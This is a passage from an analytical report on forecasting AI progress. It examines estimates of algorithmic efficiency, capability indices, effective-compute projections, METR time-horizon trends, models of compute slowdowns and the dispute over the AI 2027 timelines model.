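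Scale dependence matters for forecasts because it can make growth in compute look like progress in methods. Suppose developers adopt transformers and then invent nothing else. As compute budgets grow, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs keeps rising. A formula that allows only steady algorithmic progress over time may attribute that rise to new algorithms, underestimating k and overestimating b. The forecast will then be too optimistic if compute growth slows, because part of the apparent progress in methods will slow with it.

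The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that use "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each token. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress measured against transformers is zero. A rate measured against a network from 2012 may therefore mislead a forecaster who wants to know how much better next year's methods will be than today's.

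The experiments support scale dependence at small sizes, but the 88 per cent figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and according to Ho's essay the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain after the difference between the two networks' exponents was raised or lowered by 25 per cent. If the curves bend at larger scales, the result could change more than it did in that test.

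Ho and colleagues had also tried formulas in which the exponents differ or change over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as formulas with fixed exponents, so the historical data do not show which kind of formula is right. In his essay, Ho accepts that scale dependence probably matters but argues that better data is important too. He points out that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which gains from scale alone would not explain.

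### Estimating capability first and efficiency second

Loss on Wikipedia text gives little information about whether a model can write software or solve mathematics problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures efficiency against a broader scale of capability, which it estimates in a separate first step.

One method gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve then predicts the score from the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models were evaluated on the same benchmarks, but the overlap is enough to put them all on one scale. The fit does not use compute or release dates, so the capability estimates don't depend on assumptions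 about how either affects capability.

The scores alone do not determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fix the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

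In the second step, they relate capability to the natural logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

To find k, they compare models of different sizes within the same family. These models share a training recipe, so compute changes while the methods stay the same, which addresses both the offsetting errors and the selection problem. They then calculate b for each model and measure how fast it rises at the frontier. k averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

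The drawback of this approach is its very small sample, with only four models in each of the three families. The value of k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families. The central estimate of efficiency growth is 4, 5 or 20 times a year, depending on the family, and the full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

Ho and colleagues also estimated k in two other ways. One fitted capability to compute and release date jointly. The other related capability to compute across all models without allowing for date, which tends to make k too high because later models have both more compute and better methods. The last two columns below show how fast capability would grow with the k and b from each method.

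| Method for finding k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency | Capability growth if compute grows 5-fold a year | Capability growth if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fit to compute and date | 0.12 | 0.37 | 20-fold | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Within model families | 0.17 | 0.30 | 6-fold | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| All models, ignoring date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold | 0.56 | 0.36 |

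The three methods' estimates of efficiency differ by a factor of seven, but if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, their forecasts are almost the same, and all are close to the observed 0.55 units a year. If compute only doubled each year, the first and last forecasts would differ by about 0.09 units a year, as the formula (g′ − g)δ predicts. After five years they would be almost half a unit apart, slightly less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

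The three methods' forecasts of effective compute differ even while growth is steady. With fivefold growth in physical compute, they imply that effective compute grows 100-fold, 30-fold or 13-fold a year. A smaller k means that each unit of capability corresponds to more compute, so the same progress converts to a larger increase in effective compute.

A forecaster therefore has to take the efficiency gain and k from the same fit. Combining the 20-fold gain in the first row with the k of 0.22 in the last row would give capability growth of about 1.0 units a year, almost twice the observed rate.

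### Progress at the frontier and catching up

Some estimates avoid k. The researcher chooses a narrow band of capability, finds the first model to reach it, and measures how quickly later models reach it with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year across ten bands, with a median of about 10. The method can be unstable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that improvement were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million a year.

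Ho's essay also lists a 2025 estimate by Scher from this kind of comparison, with a median of 16-fold a year. After allowing for other considerations, Scher settled on an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Rates like these measure catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. A developer trying to build the most capable model yet has no better model to use this way. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

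| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | Compute needed for a given loss on three text collections, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Advantage of known innovations over an LSTM as compute budgets grew, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Compute needed for a given benchmark capability, from the trend among frontier models |
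| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | Compute a later model needs to match an earlier one |

The estimates measure different things over different periods, so the higher figures in the lower rows do not show that progress has accelerated. Forecasting when a small company could afford to match today's best model requires a catch-up rate, while projecting the best model itself requires a rate measured at the frontier and a value of k estimated on the same scale.

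### Uncertainty about capability itself

The Rosetta Stone method also produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses newer data and different units. To estimate the paper's error bars for capability, the researchers shifted one model's capability until the overall misfit rose by 5 per cent, and used the size of that shift as the error bar. This sensitivity test shows which capabilities the data determine poorly, but the 5 per cent threshold is arbitrary, so the bars have no stated probability of containing the true value.

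The second step treats the estimated capabilities and each Llama family's estimated k as exact. Its intervals reflect only how much b varies around its trend, so they are probably too narrow.

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry introduced a Bayesian version of the index. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, it gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit can do this because it produces a joint posterior for all the models' capabilities, including the correlations between their errors. Two models evaluated on the same tests share any error in the estimated difficulty of those tests, and much of that error cancels in a comparison. If each capability estimate had a standard error of 0.1 and the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the difference would have a standard error of 0.06, compared with 0.14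 if the errors were treated as independent.

A forecaster could also carry this uncertainty into the efficiency estimate by repeating the second step for many draws of the capabilities, as with a cut posterior. This would correct one source of overconfidence, but the three values of k in the table above would probably remain far apart. They differ mainly because each estimation method separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms differently, and more precise capability scores cannot replace larger families of models trained with the same recipe.

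## What happens when separately estimated AI trends are multiplied into a projection?

In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues extended their efficiency trend over the period from 2014 to 2023 and got a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms. Earlier research had found that the physical compute used for training doubled about every six months, from which they calculated about a million-fold growth. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute in roughly a decade. That is 10.3 orders of magnitude, 6 of which come from physical compute.

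The paper gives no range for its estimate that effective compute grew 22 billion-fold, but its other results imply a very wide one. The estimate multiplies a million-fold increase in physical compute by a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms. That algorithmic gain takes about nine and a half years at the paper's pooled estimate of one doubling every 7.8 months. The 95 per cent interval from its preferred formula runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months per doubling. Over the same period, the slow end gives a 230-fold gain and the fast end a 34-million-fold gain. Effective compute would then have grown between 230 million-fold and 34 trillion-fold, even if the figure for physical compute is exact.

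Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and give several reasons for caution. They did not observe a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. Such a comparison was unlikely because early researchers rarely trained models with large amounts of compute, but the total still comes from compounding an average rate over many years. Some innovations may stop helping as models grow, and others may do little for small models, so the researchers say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one. Developers also improved their algorithms and scaled up their models at the same time, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

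The split between compute and algorithms also depends on how it is calculated. When the two trends are multiplied, algorithms account for 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, algorithms account for only 19 per cent of the improvement in text prediction between a 2012 network and GPT-3. Across their comparisons, they estimated the share at 5 to 40 per cent.

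### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI built the Direct Approach, a model that forecasts transformative AI by multiplying trends of this kind. Epoch AI defined transformative AI as AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explainer by the research group Convergence Analysis, says the model's name reflects its use of measured scaling laws instead of a proxy such as the human brain. In this report's terms, the model is a separate fit with four components.

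| Component | How Epoch AI set it |
|---|---|
| Compute required (T) | The Chinchilla scaling law, combined with two quantities from polls of its own staff |
| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | The trend in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, adjusted for other kinds of AI and levelling off at an assumed limit |
| Spending on the largest training run (I) | $61 million in 2023, growing until it reaches an assumed share of world output |
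| Operations per dollar (F) | The trend in the speed of leading chips, plus gains from specialised designs |

Transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year in which

A × I × F > T

To estimate the required compute, Epoch AI imagined a judge who reads text and tries to tell whether a human expert or an AI wrote it. The better the AI, the more text the judge needs. A scaling law can predict how much text a perfect judge would need, but people need more, so the model multiplies this amount by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53. The staff poll put the threshold for transformative AI at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for a human judge (an 80 per cent range), based on the length of a scientific paper. At the middle of both distributions, a human judge would need about 21,000 tokens and a perfect one about 400.

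Epoch AI then simulated many possible futures. In each one, it drew a value for every uncertain parameter, projected the components forward and recorded when their product passed the requirement. Unlike a plug-in estimate, this carries the uncertainty in each component into the forecast. Two components also depend on other parts of the model. Spending grows more slowly as it approaches its maximum share of world output, and developers replace their chips sooner when chips are improving quickly.

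The published specification includes no correlation between the random draws, so a simulated future with rapid growth in spending is no more likely than any other to have rapid growth in efficiency. If investment booms speed up both, as seems plausible, the model gives too little probability to very early and very late dates.

The scaling law has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its parameter term is A/N^α, where A is now a constant of the law, and Epoch AI gave A and α separate normal distributions. For a model with 10 billion parameters, lowering α by one standard deviation, from 0.34 to 0.29, raises this term from 0.12 to 0.39 if A stays at 306. Researchers had already measured losses for models of roughly this size, so a fit with a lower α would also have a lower A. Drawing A and α separately therefore produces many scaling laws that conflict with the original measurements.

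The results were sensitive to revised inputs. Epoch AI's page gives a median date of 2029 and a 57 per cent chance by 2030. In 2024, Convergence Analysis reported a median of 2033 from the same model. The results probably differ because Epoch AI revised its growth rates for spending and efficiency in October 2023. The technical appendix still lists the older, much lower rate for spending. The revised range for spending growth is 146 to 246 per cent a year, almost entirely above the historical range of 26 to 151 per cent on the same page. The revised figures may be each year's spending as a percentage of the previous year's, in which case the growth would be 46 to 146 per cent.

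### A three-year projection

A forecaster can do a simpler version of the calculation with newer rates. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6. Ho's best guess for efficiency growth, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Multiplying the two central estimates, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year, or 125,000-fold in three years.

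If we treat both ranges as normal distributions on the logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are 0.05 orders of magnitude a year for compute and 0.55 for efficiency. With independent errors, three-year growth has an 80 per cent range of about 980-fold to 16 million-fold, and efficiency contributes 99 per cent of the variance. A forecaster who assumed that efficiency grows exactly 10-fold a year would report an 80 per cent range of 78,000-fold to 200,000-fold, which would contain the outcome about 10 per cent of the time.

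Because compute adds so little uncertainty here, its correlation with efficiency hardly matters. But the range of 4 to 6 reflects uncertainty about the average growth rate since 2020, and gives little information about whether that rate will continue. There are reasons to expect it to fall. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier training compute grows 4.8-fold a year, but the compute available for a run of fixed length grows only 3.2-fold. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a guess of about 3.5-fold a year for future growth, or possibly much lower.

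The last column of the table uses that 3.5-fold rate with an invented 80 per cent range of 2 to 6. The central projection falls to about 43,000-fold.

| Correlation between compute and efficiency | 80 per cent range, compute at 5-fold (4 to 6) | 80 per cent range, compute at 3.5-fold (2 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1,400 to 11 million | 1,100 to 1.6 million |
| 0 | 980 to 16 million | 260 to 7 million |
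| +0.8 | 680 to 23 million | 85 to 22 million |

With the wider range for compute, the upper end of the projection varies by a factor of 13 depending on the correlation. The correlation would be negative if errors in the two estimates offset each other, and positive if a slowdown in investment held back both components. The bottom row therefore applies to a forecaster who is considering a slowdown.

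### Counting the same growth twice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs that drive AI progress. Multiplying their growth rates counts growth in data twice, because training compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, so its growth already includes growth in data. If compute grows 5-fold a year because developers increase both parameters and tokens 2.24-fold, a forecaster who multiplies by another 2.24 a year for data will make a three-year projection 11 times too high.

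Data quality causes a similar problem. Ho and colleagues' method cannot distinguish better data from better use of data, so their efficiency rate includes both. Better data may account for much of the total. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared changes in models with changes in training text between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better extraction and selection of data. A forecaster who models data quality as a separate component has to remove it from the efficiency rate.

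A less obvious double count occurs when efficiency depends on compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' mixture-of-experts example, the advantage of a fixed modern design over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year because developers keep training larger models. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate Gundlach and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage about 2.2-fold.

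If compute only doubles each year, the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 27 per cent a year and effective compute grows 2.5-fold. A forecaster who lowers the compute rate but leaves the efficiency rate at 63 per cent projects 3.3-fold growth. After three years, the projection is about twice as high as it should be.

The curve that converts effective compute into performance can also lead to double counting. If the forecaster fitted that curve to transformers, it already includes the benefit of using transformers at larger scales. Adding the 63 per cent a year counts this benefit again, even if compute keeps growing at its old rate, and the error reaches a factor of 4.3 after three years.

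*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how far this dependence could go in an extreme case. The usual formula multiplies algorithms A by training compute T. The alternative it considers behaves like

capability = T × min(A, T)

With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A further has no effect until developers get more compute. The usual formula would instead give 100,000 once A reached 1,000.

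The paper also gives a reason a compute slowdown might be less damaging. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that work better at the existing scale. The historical record can't show how well they would succeed, because compute has not stopped growing.

### Extending the record of task lengths

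A forecaster can avoid these multiplications by fitting a trend directly to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. It is measured in minutes or hours, so anyone can add new measurements to the record, unlike with effective compute.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives three trends, depending on how much of the record the fit includes:

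| Data used | Doubling time | Growth if the trend continues for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 48-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 330-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 5,000-fold |

The choice of starting year therefore changes the three-year forecast by a factor of about 100. The range for effective compute in the projection above is wider, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because this forecast is of task length, while effective compute is an input to performance. The fastest trend is also based on the shortest period. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. The correction lowers the latest values by at most a third of a doubling.

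The bigger problem is that the tests can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The newest data point is therefore a lower bound. A direct fit relies entirely on past measurements of its target, so it gets weaker just when forecasters most want to know whether growth has changed.

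In their 2025 work on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues reached the time horizon in two steps. They extended the trend in their capability scale and converted the result with a formula fitted to models that METR had tested:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For October 2028, the researchers forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. We can reproduce both ends of the interval by starting from GPT-5's capability of 2.65, adding three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year, and applying the formula that converts capability to time horizon. So the interval includes uncertainty about how fast capability will grow, but not about the conversion formula.

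The same calculation with the central rate of 0.55 gives about 8 weeks, so the 17-week figure seems to come from a steeper path. Both figures are in calendar weeks of 168 hours. Seventeen calendar weeks equal about 71 working weeks of 40 hours, well over a year of one person's work.

### Tying task length to compute

Extending METR's trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, keep the record of time horizons as the target but add a model of how it depends on compute. They write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, E for the compute used in research experiments and A for algorithmic efficiency. Their first assumption is that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

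Y = F(AC)

The second describes how researchers find better algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more progress researchers make with more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles at the point where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Otherwise it would keep rising or falling. In the long run,

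growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

All growth rates here are on the logarithmic scale. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If a company always splits its research compute R between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as R. Substituting gives

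growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

The three unknown parameters appear only in the combination γ(1 + λ/β). Both the horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates in the past, so the forecaster can estimate the whole combination as one number, the ratio of the two growth rates:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The forecaster doesn't need to know how much of the past gain came from algorithms and how much from compute, because the model makes both contributions depend on compute. This avoids offsetting errors. It also means that a compute slowdown reduces projected growth much more than it would in a projection from separate trends. If compute growth fell by half, the horizon's growth would also fall by half. A forecaster who multiplied 5-fold compute growth by 3.5-fold efficiency growth and left the efficiency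 rate unchanged would predict a fall of only 28 per cent.

Whitfill and colleagues' theory implies that, for a fixed training recipe, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and that the slope is the same for every recipe. Their one experimental check used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with horizons mostly inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups, or 95 per cent after they adjusted for how each model's compute was divided between size and data. The slope was about 0.45.

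That slope also allows a rough check on the combined ratio. In a separate estimate for OpenAI, Whitfill and Ho put λ/β at about 0.95, so γ(1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. The observed ratio is close to 1, because OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. The agreement is encouraging, but both the slope and the estimate of λ/β are uncertain.

The forecast uses tax filings and data collected by Epoch AI to estimate OpenAI's past research compute. For OpenAI's future spending, it uses company projections that the news site The Information reported in September 2025, and it assumes that computing power per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028, then slows.

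Under this plan, AI completes one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80 per cent reliability on the same tasks seven years later than under the simple trend. For one-week tasks, 50 per cent reliability comes only two years later.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles twice a year for three years and once a year after that. A milestone six doublings away is still reached in three years. One eight doublings away takes five years instead of four, and one twelve doublings away takes nine instead of six. If the slowdown began a year later, the last milestone would take eight years.

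The trend lines in the experiment also bent slightly at the top, which suggests that additional compute may bring smaller gains at larger scales. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. This uncertain bend, seen in two model families, can therefore affect the projection more than the difference between the two compute paths in the original forecast.

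The most contestable assumption is that compute limits research and labour doesn't. This rules out a future in which AI systems automate AI research and improve algorithms quickly without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a process begins, if it does. They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, though it doesn't account for a sudden increase in AI labour. In that version, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent in the original.

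Past data are little help in judging the assumption because compute grew steadily throughout that period. The prediction that growth will halve when compute growth halves comes from the theory, and only a period of much slower or faster compute growth would test it properly.

Recent horizon measurements do not fit the constant ratio well. METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its average since 2019. For the ratio to stay the same, the growth rate of research compute would have had to more than double, but Epoch AI reports no such change in frontier training compute. Spending on experiments could have risen faster than training compute, or new training methods may have raised the horizon for a given amount of compute, in which case the ratio has changed.

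The 2033 date therefore looks late. If a month means about 170 working hours, a month-long task is 3.4 doublings above the 16 hours that METR measured in early 2026. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, models would reach month-long tasks around the start of 2028, roughly when the slowdown in OpenAI's plan begins. The argument about delays would then apply mainly to tasks longer than a month.

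The compute plan is more than a year old, and OpenAI may have changed it. Later figures for the whole industry are mixed. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute is growing 5-fold a year, and it expects its main trends to continue through 2030. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta to have one with the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which is growth of a little over 2-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales and data centres for a while if companies train models for longer, combine data centres or give one model a larger share of their chips. It can't do so indefinitely, so a slowdown is still likely even if its timing has changed.

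### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, relied on a timelines model that also extended METR's trend. The model gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The forecasters used their own judgement for parameters they could not determine from the record.

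titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to much of this. The author, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, wanted a model to have either a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone based decisions on it. The superexponential curve was a main target. The critique also covered parameters that had no error bars even though the forecast was especially sensitive to them.

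A hypothetical example shows why the match with past data matters for such a curve. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time. The doublings then take 6, 5.4, 4.9 months and so on, which add up to 60 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite time horizon after five years, whether the horizon today is one minute or one week.

The same two parameters also imply that each earlier doubling took 11 per cent longer than the one after it, so the previous six should have taken about 53 months in total. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is almost six doublings in 29 months. Each parameter may look reasonable on its own, but together they imply that past doublings took nearly twice as long as they did.

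The forecasters replied that their model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available. They argued that publishing it made their reasoning transparent and let others criticise and improve it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a related defence by a third party, traces much of the disagreement to how closely each calculation and graph should match past data. Its author thought titotal was right to look for gaps but sometimes demanded too close a match.

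*The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique and describes an earlier run of the forecasters' code with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero. Changing this parameter is a useful test of how much the forecast depends on it, but it doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. METR's later data have moved towards shorter doubling times. This supports the forecasters' expectation of acceleration but doesn't confirm their particular curve, since a single change to a faster constant rate would also fit.

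There is a good case for titotal's standard when the record contains enough data to reject a set of parameters. A forecaster can still predict a break from the past, but has to explain why the break begins now. When several curves fit the record equally well, asking for a closer match won't help choose between them, and the forecast should include them all.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, released an updated model in June 2025, after titotal had written most of the critique. titotal said the new model was better on some points but most of the objections still stood. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the time horizon currently doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At a constant rate, it would grow about 7-fold a year, close to the 7.6-fold that Ho and colleagues' conversion formula gives for capability growth of 0.55 units a year.
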